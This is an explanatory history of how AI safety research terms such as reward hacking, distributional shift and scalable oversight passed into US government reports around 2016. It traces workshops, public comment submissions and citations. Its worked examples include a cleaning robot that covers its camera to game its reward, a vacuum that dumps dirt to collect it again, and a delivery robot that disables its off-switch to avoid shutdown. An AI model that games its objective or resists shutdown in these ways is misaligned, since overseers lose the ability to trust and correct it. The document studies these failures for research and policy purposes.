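# How machine learning safety research vocabulary entered government AI documents

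## What the research terms mean and how a term reaches a government document

Machine learning safety is a field of computer science that studies why systems that learn from data cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers use terms such as reward hacking, distributional shift, safe exploration, scalable oversight and robustness. These terms began to appear in government reports in 2016, and over the next ten years they also appeared in research plans, official guidance and statutes. Some were footnoted to a research paper, while others had no source given, and a few were words that engineers and civil servants had already used for decades. To find out where a drafter got a term, who settled on the wording and whether the technical meaning was kept, a reader needs to know what researchers meant by the term and how much can be inferred from a shared word.

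Much of the vocabulary appears in one paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five research problems and illustrates each with the same fictional office-cleaning robot. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, focused on practical faults in current methods rather than on superintelligent machines.

### Accidents and their causes

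Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful behaviour that the designer did not intend and that results from poor design. This definition excludes deliberate harm. In a footnote, they distinguish "security", where an adversary attacks a legitimate system (for example, a criminal fools a face recognition program), from "abuse", where an adversary uses a system they control to attack other people.

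Most of the examples Amodei and colleagues give concern reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer writes the rule that computes the reward, and researchers call this rule the objective function. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by whether the design problem lay in the objective itself, the difficulty of checking it, or the learning.

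Negative side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective. Researchers also call this fault goal misspecification, meaning that the goal written into the system differs from the one the designer had in mind. Negative side effects are harm to parts of the environment that the objective does not mention. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way of the fastest route, the robot will knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list every breakable thing in a room. Penalizing any change to the room fails for a different reason, because the robot would then resist changes that people make.

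Reward hacking means that a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose an office-cleaning robot loses 1 point for every mess its camera sees, and the office contains ten messes. If it loses 2 points for the effort of cleaning them all but only 0.5 for the effort of covering its camera, it scores higher by covering the camera.

| Action | Messes the camera sees | Cost of the action | Reward as written | Score the designer had in mind |
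|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Clean all ten messes | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 |

The last column counts all the messes in the room, not just those in view. By that count, covering the camera is the worst of the three actions, but it scores highest under the written reward, so an agent that maximises that reward will cover the camera. Raising the penalty to 100 points per mess does not help. Doing nothing then scores −1,000, but cleaning still scores −2 and covering still scores −0.5, since both bring the number of visible messes to zero. An extra penalty of more than 1.5 points for covering the camera would remove this trick but leave others, such as turning to face a clean wall. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call partially observed goals, where the designer cares about the state of the room but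 can reward only what a sensor registers.

In the vase case, the robot does the job but breaks something along the way, while in the camera case it gets an excellent score without doing the job. Later paraphrases can easily lose this difference.

Scalable oversight means supervising a system well when the designer knows what good behaviour looks like but frequent human judgement of it is impractical. For an office-cleaning robot, the ideal objective might be how happy its user would be after a few hours spent inspecting the result. Nobody will spend a few hours on each of thousands of training runs, so the designer uses something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which can lead to side effects and reward hacking. Olah's Google Research blog post of June 2016, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, adds that a system that asks people for feedback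 too often would be annoying. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment to measure the problem. The agent sees its reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes, and the experimenters judge it on all of them to find out whether it can learn nearly as fast as an agent that sees every reward.

An agent can cause harm while it is learning, even if its objective is correct. It has to try unfamiliar actions to discover which ones work, and common methods choose some of them at random. Safe exploration means learning this way without taking actions that have very bad results. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can write fixed rules against known dangers, such as making a robot helicopter climb automatically whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them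 all. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the dangers for a system that runs a power grid.

Distributional shift means that the data or situations a system encounters in use differ from those it was trained on. Formally, if p₀ is the distribution of cases in training and p\* is the distribution in deployment, shift means that p₀ ≠ p\*.

Take a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which gets 95 per cent of familiar cases right. In use, 30 per cent of the cases are of a new kind, and on these it gets 60 per cent right. Its overall accuracy is then

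0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.665 + 0.180 = 0.845,

or 84.5 per cent. A developer who tests only on cases drawn from p₀ will report 95 per cent and will be telling the truth about p₀. The users get 15.5 errors in every hundred cases where the test promised 5, and 12 of those 15.5 fall on the new kind.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on p\* and also detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. In their experience, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and often assigned high confidence to its mistakes.

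Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving each training case the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where x is the input. If the new kind made up 1 per cent of the training data in the example, each such case would count 30 times over, and the estimate would depend heavily on a handful of cases. If the training data held none, the denominator would be zero and the method would not work. The method also assumes that the relationship between input and correct answer stays the same when the inputs change, and Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption with the available data.

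### Robustness and other neighbouring terms

Several other terms appear alongside these five. Robustness means acceptable behaviour when conditions change, and documents differ on whether the change is natural, hostile or either. *Concrete Problems* uses the phrase "robustness to distributional shift", which specifies the kind of change, but guidance written from 2019 onwards used "robustness" much more broadly. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems, such as altered inputs or poisoned training data, and of defences against them. An attacker who alters an image until a classifier mislabels it also produces inputs unlike the training data, but the attacker searches for the worst input, whereas ordinary shift involves no opponent. A system that copes with fog on its camera can therefore still fail when someone puts a carefully chosen sticker on a road sign.

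Value alignment means making a system's goals match people's intentions or values. It is broader than avoiding goal misspecification because it also raises the question of whose values count. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, though official definitions vary. The term describes an outcome rather than a mechanism such as reward hacking, so a document may warn of loss of control without explaining how it would happen.

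"Verification and validation" is an older engineering phrase. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it meets its users' needs. The robot with the covered camera passes verification if the specification is the written reward, but it fails validation.

### The routes, and who holds the pen

A term can enter a government document in several ways, which differ in who writes the published text.

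- Cited research: an official reads a published paper and quotes or paraphrases it. The researchers chose the words of the paper, but the official decides which of them to take and what to say about them, usually without asking.
- Workshop: officials invite researchers to speak and then write up what they heard. A speaker can put a term into the room, and the staff who draft the document decide whether it leaves the room.
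- Request for information: a US agency formally calls for written public comments before it drafts a document. Respondents write their own submissions and agency staff write the document, but the agency also writes the questions, so a word may pass from government to respondent and back again.
- Testimony: a witness appears before a committee of a legislature, makes a statement and answers questions. The transcript preserves the witness's own words. The committee's members and their staff write any report that follows.
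- Advisory committee: a government appoints outside experts to give joint advice. Here the outsiders, often with a secretariat of officials, write the advice themselves, and the government decides how much of it to adopt.
- Secondment: an outside expert takes a temporary posting in a government body. The expert may then draft official text directly, subject to the approval of superiors, and such text seldom carries the drafter's name.
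- Laboratory submission: a company that builds AI systems sends officials a document of its own, either in answer to a public call or unprompted. The company controls every word of what it sends and none of what officials make of it.

These routes overlapped in 2016. In late June, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which limited answers to 2,000 words and listed eleven topics, including "the safety and control issues for AI". A respondent who wrote about "safety and control" may simply have been answering the question. OSTP published the answers in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which opens with one from a company, Skymind.

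The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a participant's account of the sequence in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016): a June workshop on safety and control, the general call for comments, MIRI's own submission, and a report in October. In what appears to be that submission, MIRI recommended *Concrete Problems* by name. The paper's first author also spoke at the workshop. The drafters could therefore have met the same five terms in the paper, at the workshop or in MIRI's submission, and we can't determine which came first from the final wording alone.

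### Grades of evidence

Claims that researchers influenced a document therefore need a scale. The following one runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

1. Quotation with citation: the drafter reproduces a researcher's words and names the source.
2. Matching wording without citation: a distinctive phrase, definition or example appears in both texts, and the later one gives no source.
3. Citation without use of the terms: the drafter lists the paper but writes in other words.
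4. A researcher's presence in the process: someone who used the terms spoke, advised, submitted comments or worked in the office.
5. The same word alone.

The clearest case of quotation with citation is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The Council's staff reproduced the cleaning-robot descriptions of all five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited the paper in a footnote. The citation doesn't establish who brought the paper to the drafters' attention, although the Council recorded that several workshop speakers had referred to it.

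A close match can show which version of a text a drafter used. In the Council's quotation, the example of distributional shift is a robot whose habits from factory floors may be "outright dangerous in an office". The current overview of *Concrete Problems* reverses the example, so that strategies learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. But a June 2016 blog post, Conscious Entities' *rules for robots*, has the Council's version almost word for word, and the later chapter on the subject in the current paper still moves from factory to office. Most likely, the paper's first version put the factory first, its writers later revised the overview, and the Council's staff had copied the earlier text. The staff might also have copied it from someone else's quotation. Even without the Council's footnote, the order of the example would have tied its text to the paper.

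Matching wording ranks above a bare citation partly because a missing citation often means very little. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) required every respondent to include a statement that the government might reuse the contents "without attribution". The Federal Register (2025) notice for that year's national AI research plan set the same condition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) included the statement above the introduction to its Action Plan submission. Under those terms, drafters could copy a whole paragraph without citing its source.

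Officials sometimes copy outsiders' wording into regulations. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matched 42.3 million public comments, sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, to the rules that followed. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they had modified, and from 26 per cent of those matched to newly added provisions. A language model assigned these labels, and a hand check of 70 cases confirmed 80 per cent of them. The law obliges agencies to consider the comments they receive on binding rules but imposes no such duty for reports and research plans, so the percentages do not apply to those documents. They do make it plausible that such documents borrow wording without citing it. However, matching wording does not prove borrowing, since both texts may have drawn on a third.

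A government document can cite a source out of courtesy or caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments, including those they reject, to build a record they can defend in court. Agencies face less of that pressure when they write a research plan. Still, if a plan cites *Concrete Problems* and then refers only to "trustworthy systems", the citation shows that the office knew of the paper but not that it found the paper's vocabulary useful.

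Taking part in a drafting process gives people a chance to influence the document, but it doesn't show that they did. The hundreds of people who attend a workshop or answer a call for comments cannot all have shaped the result, and Tran and colleagues note that computational studies of large comment collections find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. They also cite Carpenter's warning that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish that the group captured the regulator. Similarly, if a researcher joins an agency in March and the agency uses the term "robustness" in a June document, the researcher may have influenced the wording, but the timing is also consistent with many other explanations.

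### Why "robustness" needs more proof than "reward hacking"

How much a shared word proves depends on how likely the drafter was to use it anyway. Probability theory puts this as a ratio:

P(word appears | drafter drew on the research) ÷ P(word appears | drafter did not).

Invented figures can illustrate why "reward hacking" is stronger evidence than "robust" that a document's drafters drew on safety research. Suppose "robust" appears in 90 per cent of AI policy documents whose drafters drew on the research and 80 per cent of those whose drafters did not. The word is only 1.125 times as likely to appear in the first group, so finding it is almost no evidence of such influence. If "reward hacking" appears in 20 per cent of the first group and 0.5 per cent of the second, it is 40 times as likely to appear in the first, and its presence would be hard to explain unless the drafters had drawn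 on the research. Its absence would prove little, because most drafters who knew the research would leave it out.

The real figures are unknown, but older uses of "robust" and "safe" are easy to find, including in some of the documents at issue. One page after quoting the five problems, the National Science and Technology Council observed that mature engineering fields do better at making systems that are "predictable, reliable, robust, safe, and secure". The comparison is with engineering disciplines that have long histories, and the footnote, on how such disciplines mature, cites a 1990 article on software engineering. The same report also refers to the "robustness" of algorithmic decisions in a passage about accountability. At least some uses of "robust" in the report, then, were not borrowed from machine learning.

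"Oversight" has a similar problem. In government it ordinarily means the supervision of agencies, as it does in the Council's summary of a workshop speaker who compared the role of AI in public decisions with that of administrative agencies. It refers to the research only when "scalable" comes before it, and even that phrase was not quite settled in 2016. Amodei and colleagues wrote "scalable supervision" in the abstract of their paper that year and mostly "scalable oversight" in the body. A government document that used the rarer "scalable supervision" would suggest that its drafter had read the abstract.

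The other terms fall in between. "Side effects" is common in medicine and ordinary speech. Researchers had already written a lot about "safe exploration" before 2016, and Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems, so the phrase suggests machine learning research in general rather than their paper. MIRI described safe exploration as learning efficiently "without performing high-risk experiments", which differs from the wording in *Concrete Problems*, so a document that echoed either description would give some clue to its source.

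"Reward hacking" becomes weaker evidence of borrowing from the research over time. Even in the week the paper came out, a drafter could have picked up its ideas second-hand, for instance from Krakovna (2016), *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. As a term spreads into journalism and company reports, more people use it without having read the research, so "reward hacking" is stronger evidence in a document from 2016 than in one from 2026. The words "robustness" and "safety" alone are next to no evidence in either year. A claim that a document borrowed them from the research needs a citation, a distinctive example, or a definition that includes the technical content, such as a requirement that a system perform acceptably on data unlike its training data and detect when it does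 not.

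## Rival vocabularies for unsafe AI before the White House asked, 2009 to mid-2016

When OSTP asked the public about "safety and control" in June 2016, researchers and engineers had been describing unsafe AI for years. An official could have taken terms from the scholarly society of AI researchers, a set of research priorities published in 2015, the US military's autonomy engineers, writers on superintelligence, or *Concrete Problems*, also published in June 2016. These sources often used different names for the same fault, and they sometimes meant different faults by a term they shared.

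### The scholarly society

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

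Unlike the biologists, who had met with some urgency during a moratorium on their research, the AI researchers were under no such pressure. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. They described "loss of control" mostly as a fear spread by novels and films, and one subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely it was. The panel did want more research on verifying how complex systems behave, to minimise "unexpected outcomes". It also looked for "rough edges" where AI touched society, such as malware that learns about its victims, and asked who would be liable for the "costly, unforeseen behaviors" of autonomous systems. These phrases describe bad results without identifying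 what in a system's design produces them. An official who read the report would have found reasons to fund verification but no list of faults to look for.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years on, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers thought differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new long-running study at Stanford back to the panel. That study made "Loss of Control of AI systems" a research heading, though the phrase had belonged to science fiction about five years earlier.

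In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They still thought that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what researchers understood about the limits of computation. But they urged colleagues to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risk was very small. They also pointed out that a system with access to financial markets or weapons could be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

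Most of Dietterich and Horvitz's article deals with five nearer-term risks: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy, and effects on jobs and wealth. The Sorcerer's Apprentice refers to a system that follows instructions too literally, such as a self-driving car that might drive at 125 mph when a passenger tells it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted such a system to work out what people mean, and to stop and ask when unsure. Shared autonomy refers to the difficulty of passing control between a machine and a person, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft has been doing.

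They classed the problem of behaving well in "unforeseen situations" under bugs. As one remedy, they proposed a "self-monitoring" architecture, in which one process monitors the rest of the system, compares the system's actions with the designer's intentions and intervenes if they diverge. This proposal is specific enough to trace in later documents, and a very similar one appears in the 2016 federal research plan.

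### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical problem differently. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. They drafted the text with help from people at a 2015 conference, and *AI Magazine* published it that year. It was also the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. They sorted research on reliable behaviour into four areas:

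- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, or "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The first two, verification and validation, are an older engineering pair, so a federal official with a technical background might well have known them already. Russell and colleagues applied them to AI by writing out the form a proof about an AI system would take, "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still cause harm if the assumptions φ are false in the real world or the requirements ψ are wrong.

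Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, it will dump the dirt and collect it again. On a floor with 10 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once scores 10, while one that repeats the cycle nine more times scores 100 and leaves the floor no cleaner. Russell and colleagues would have the requirement refer to the cleanliness of the floor. But a robot knows about the floor only through its sensors, so it could still appear to meet that requirement by covering its camera, as in *Concrete Problems*. Russell and colleagues classed this kind of failure under validity, while *Concrete Problems* called it reward hacking.

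Verification is also harder for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can prove that conventional code is correct because the machine that runs it is fixed and known, but a robot's designer only partly knows the surroundings it will work in. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, but mostly for simple settings in which every training case comes from the same distribution, and even there they can require impractically large samples.

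The word "robust" in the title covers all four areas. Russell and colleagues took it to mean that the benefits are guaranteed and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A few months after this paper went online, *Concrete Problems* applied the word to distributional shift. Safety researchers were therefore already using the broad sense that later became common in official guidance, and a drafter who used it may have been following them faithfully.

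Some people contributed to more than one of these academic vocabularies. Russell and colleagues thanked Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman for their feedback, so the society's writing and the research priorities aren't independent sources for a phrase that appears in both.

### The military's testing problem

The US military had a more practical reason to worry about unsafe autonomy, since it had to certify machines before using them. In 2011, the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for science and technology spending, and the department later set up the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group of its own laboratories, to coordinate the work. Jon Bornstein, who led the group, presented *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) to a defence industry conference that March. The slides listed four "hard problems" in testing autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense's *Technology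 Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) explained more fully two months later.

State-space explosion means that the number of situations a system could face grows too fast for anyone to test them all. A system with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations (2²⁰), which take less than 18 minutes to test at 1,000 a second. With 40 conditions there are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰), which take nearly 35 years at the same rate. Unpredictable environments make this worse, because they include other actors who respond to what the system does. Emergent behaviour arises when systems interact with consequences that nobody intended. The fourth problem, human-machine communication, concerns the handover of tasks between operator and machine, and how an operator can trust a system that nobody has tested exhaustively.

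The department's staff wrote that fielded systems had "very limited robustness" to changing conditions and called them brittle, since they relied on a human operator to act as monitor and kill switch. As a partial solution, they proposed "sandboxing" systems that learn, which means limiting what the software can do while it runs. This was a year before *Concrete Problems*, so official uses of "robustness", "brittleness" or "unintended consequences" can be explained without any machine learning paper. The vocabulary had also reached Congress. In U.S. Air Force (2015) testimony to the House of Representatives that November, the witness listed the same four areas of autonomy research as Bornstein, including testing and verification.

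The 2016 federal research plan from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, credits Bornstein's presentation for a list of four safety challenges, including "goal misspecification". That term is not among his four hard problems or the four in the department's strategy. The plan's other three challenges, which are complex environments, emergent behaviour and human-machine interaction, do correspond to his. Most likely, the plan merges his first two problems into one and takes "goal misspecification" from another source. The footnote crediting Bornstein is therefore poor evidence for the origin of that term, though it is good evidence for where the list came from.

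The closest complaint in the defence strategy is that nobody wrote verifiable requirements for autonomous systems. The vacuum cleaner example shows a different fault, because its requirement was precise and the robot met it.

### Writing about superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and papers from MIRI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy dealt with machines far more capable than people. Bostrom called the general difficulty of keeping such a machine acting as people wish "the control problem". Russell and colleagues covered this work in the second half of their paper, which gave officials a short and respectable summary.

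Nobody can write down everything people care about. Russell and colleagues noted that even translating the law literally into a mathematical objective is far beyond reach, and that the result would work badly anyway because lawmakers assume that whoever applies a law will share ordinary human values. One proposed solution was value learning, in which a system would try to infer what people want by watching what they do. In one version, called inverse reinforcement learning, the program works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it.

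Confinement means keeping a system in a "container" where it can do little damage. It resembles the military's sandboxing, but the military wanted to limit a learning system so that it could be used in the field without exhaustive tests. Writers on superintelligence wanted to keep a system that might be unsafe away from the world. Value learning and confinement later appeared in the 2016 federal plan.

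These writers also argued that a capable system would resist being switched off, whatever its task. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and expects to deliver 100 by evening, but its owner plans to shut it down at noon, when it will have delivered 50. If it loses 1 point for disabling the switch, it can still score 99 instead of 50. The robot avoids shutdown because it would deliver fewer parcels, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. MIRI researchers and a colleague used the word "corrigible" for a system that lacks this tendency. The argument assumes that the system understands the switch and plans far enough ahead to disable it, so in 2015 the risk was easy to dismiss as remote.

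### How *Concrete Problems* addressed outsiders

Amodei and colleagues released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on 21 June 2016. They knew most of the earlier vocabularies and described several in their related work section. They praised engineers who had formally verified the whole federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. They wrote that MIRI's work was more philosophical and had not focused much on present systems.

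The word "accident" made the subject sound familiar. Transport and factory inspectors already investigate accidents, and the word does not suggest that the machine has bad intentions. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussions often called the same subject "AI safety", and they described accidents as a problem in almost any branch of engineering. They also argued that "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents were unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The cleaning robot example also made the subject familiar, because a reader needs no mathematics to see why a robot shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

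Some of the ideas were older than their names. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", a term from the superintelligence literature for an agent taking control of its own reward signal, and Krakovna treated the two terms as synonyms in her summary. "Reward hacking" was easier to understand and also covered simpler tricks, such as hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up.

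In its announcement on 22 June, Google Research described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". This was accurate for much of what the public had read about superintelligence, but less accurate for the work of Dietterich and Horvitz, the first half of the research priorities, or the work of military engineers who had to certify equipment. Google Research also called the five problems "minor issues today" and "long-term research questions", while the paper presented them as ready for immediate experiments. Policy readers could therefore see the problems as a present concern or a future one, depending on which text they read.

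Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, discussed this in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute that August. His interest began with existing systems, such as speech recognisers that failed on accented speech and a Google photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and found them "thought provoking", but he wanted researchers to focus for now on the kind of system that already existed. He placed the paper in a "middle space" between scattered technical work and visionary writing about the far future.

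He did not reject the long-term worries. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if side effects, reward hacking and the other problems occurred in a system more powerful than people, and he was glad that someone was thinking about them. He told Conn's listeners that his difference with that community was "more tactical", in that he valued problems he could test, fix and test again. By this account, the same five terms applied in both debates, so a reader could not tell from the terms alone whether a government document that used them was about office robots, superintelligence or both.

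Amodei also reported that the reception had been very positive, even from Etzioni, the AAAI panellist who had become a prominent critic of long-term warnings. Etzioni had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei was not a neutral judge of his own paper's reception, but Etzioni's praise suggests that the plain framing appealed to at least one reader unconvinced by the superintelligence literature.

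### Where the terms match

The table sets the nearest equivalents side by side.

| Fault | Dietterich and Horvitz | Russell and colleagues | Department of Defense | Superintelligence writers | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated goal is wrong | Sorcerer's Apprentice | Failure of validity | No direct equivalent | Value alignment, as part of the control problem | Wrong objective function |
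| Conditions differ from those expected | Unforeseen situations | False assumption about the environment | Unpredictable environments | Concepts that fail in radically new contexts | Distributional shift |
| People cannot supervise closely enough | Shared autonomy | Control | Human-machine communication | Value learning, as a remedy | Scalable oversight |
| People cannot stop or correct the system | Loss of control | Control | Loss of the operator as kill switch | Corrigibility and confinement, as remedies | Shutdown, mentioned in passing |

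"Goal misspecification" fits the first row, but the other terms in that row mean different things. The airport passenger gives a bad instruction to a finished car, while a wrong objective function is usually a designer's mistake that shapes the system during training. Better training might teach the car to interpret the passenger sensibly, but it would only make the vacuum cleaner dump dirt more efficiently. The control problem is broader than either because it includes how to stop a system whose goal has turned out to be wrong.

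In the second row, distributional shift is the narrowest term, because it applies only to systems that learn. An autopilot with hand-written rules can meet an unpredictable environment, but it has no training distribution. An official who wrote that a system "may face conditions its designers never considered" could have been drawing on any of the columns.

The third row matches least well. Scalable oversight is mostly a problem during training, before anyone uses the system. The military's problem arises later, when an operator has seconds to understand what the machine is doing and take over. More frequent feedback in training would help with scalable oversight but might not help that operator at all.

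"Control" had at least two meanings by 2016. Russell and colleagues used it to mean keeping a person able to intervene when discussing vehicles and weapons, and building a machine that would not resist the intervention when discussing very capable systems. OSTP asked about "safety and control" without specifying which meaning it intended, so an aviation engineer and a MIRI researcher could both answer the question but write about different problems.

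## The White House workshops, submissions and report of 2016

The White House began its inquiry into AI on 3 May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops, according to Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, the White House promised that the workshops would feed into a public report later that year.

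Also in May, the government set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the National Science and Technology Council, with members from 20 departments and agencies. The subcommittee produced the report, which the Council credits to "staff" without naming the drafters. But Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee, opened the safety workshop, and its executive secretary, Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the chief technology officer, collected the public comments for OSTP.

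| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Felten announces the workshops |
| 24 May | Workshop on law and governance, Seattle |
| 7 June | Workshop on AI for social good, Washington |
| 21 June | Amodei and colleagues release *Concrete Problems* |
| 23 June | Workshop on emerging topics, Palo Alto |
| 27 June | Technical workshop on safety and control, Pittsburgh; OSTP's request for information appears in the Federal Register |
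| 28 June | Public workshop on safety and control, Pittsburgh |
| 7 July | Workshop on social and economic effects, New York |
| 22 July | Comments close |
| 6 September | OSTP publishes 161 responses |
| 12 October | Date of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |

Felten had announced four workshops, but the Council counted five because it included the Palo Alto session. More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person.

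### Two days in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon University hosted the safety workshop jointly with OSTP. Its advance description (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016) gave the example of an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers added that the problem gets harder when a system changes its own behaviour through machine learning or interacts with other systems that are also learning. Unpredictable environments and emergent behaviour would have been familiar to military test engineers. The organisers attributed the difficulty to the system's complexity and surroundings, whereas side effects and reward hacking come from the objective the designer wrote.

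Spice (2016) wrote in the university's press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, that 17 technical experts would take part. Polhemus (2016) announced in *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop* that Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, was one of the invited speakers.

There were two events. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists an "exploratory technical workshop" on 27 June, with talks by Felten, Eric Horvitz and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Dario Amodei spoke that day in a session with Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon and Robert Rahmer of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The public workshop followed on 28 June. Felten and Bill Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon opened it, and the speakers included John Launchbury of DARPA,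 the military's research agency.

The Council's staff wrote that Amodei, the paper's first author, spoke at the safety workshop, which they dated to 28 June. Either they treated the two days as one event or he spoke on both. The 27 June programme is useful evidence of how the paper's vocabulary reached the government, because it places Amodei at the same meeting as Felten, the subcommittee's co-chair, six days after the paper's release. It doesn't prove that Felten stayed for Amodei's talk or hadn't already read the paper.

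### The 161 responses

Respondents had 25 days to answer the request for information. The White House (2016) counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofit organisations and companies. These came from at most 157 different respondents, because OSTP printed everything it received and some respondents appear more than once. A student's comment appears twice, one man's three short comments are numbered separately, and X, the research company formerly called Google X, is listed as both respondent 104 and respondent 106.

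The 161 responses varied widely. The American College of Radiology answered the question on safety and control by proposing certification for medical imaging software. Another respondent's entire answer was "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Asimov's. MIRI reprinted selected passages about safety and long-term risk, warning that it had left out context. Its selection makes the safety debate easy to find but doesn't show how common any opinion was among all the responses.

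### X's version of scalable oversight

X endorsed all five research problems by name. Its staff called them "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind" and explained each in a few words. Alphabet owned both X and Google, where Amodei had worked on the paper, so the endorsement was not independent.

Most of X's explanations are sound but thin. It described reward hacking as "cleaning robots simply covering up messes rather than cleaning them", which keeps the distinction between cheating and doing damage. For distributional shift, X asked for systems that work well outside their training environment, but it left out the other half of the problem, that a system should recognise when it has left that environment.

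X described scalable oversight less accurately, as "creating systems that are independent enough not to need constant supervision". Both X and Amodei and colleagues started from the fact that nobody can supervise a machine constantly, but X made independence the goal, while Amodei and colleagues wanted to make a small amount of supervision go further.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds 200 stray objects, of which 190 are candy wrappers and ten are phones. If it asks about every object, it makes no mistakes, but its owner has to answer 200 questions. If it throws everything away without asking, it gets 95 per cent of the objects right but destroys ten phones. Amodei and colleagues wanted a robot that asks about perhaps 20 objects, learns what people keep, and treats the other 180 as its owner would wish. X's wording doesn't rule out the robot that throws everything away. That robot is independent,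 and whether it "needs" supervision depends on a standard of good behaviour that X did not mention.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, also referred to autonomy in its response (97). In the text MIRI reprinted, the institute kept the standard that algorithms working with more autonomy should act "as if under close human oversight", which X's version does not include.

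X's reading is understandable. In an interview Conn published in August, Amodei explained the problem by saying that he didn't want a robot asking him questions every two minutes. He hoped it could ask the first couple of times and then work out for itself what he would keep. A listener could easily remember that the robot should ask fewer questions and forget that it must still judge correctly what he would keep.

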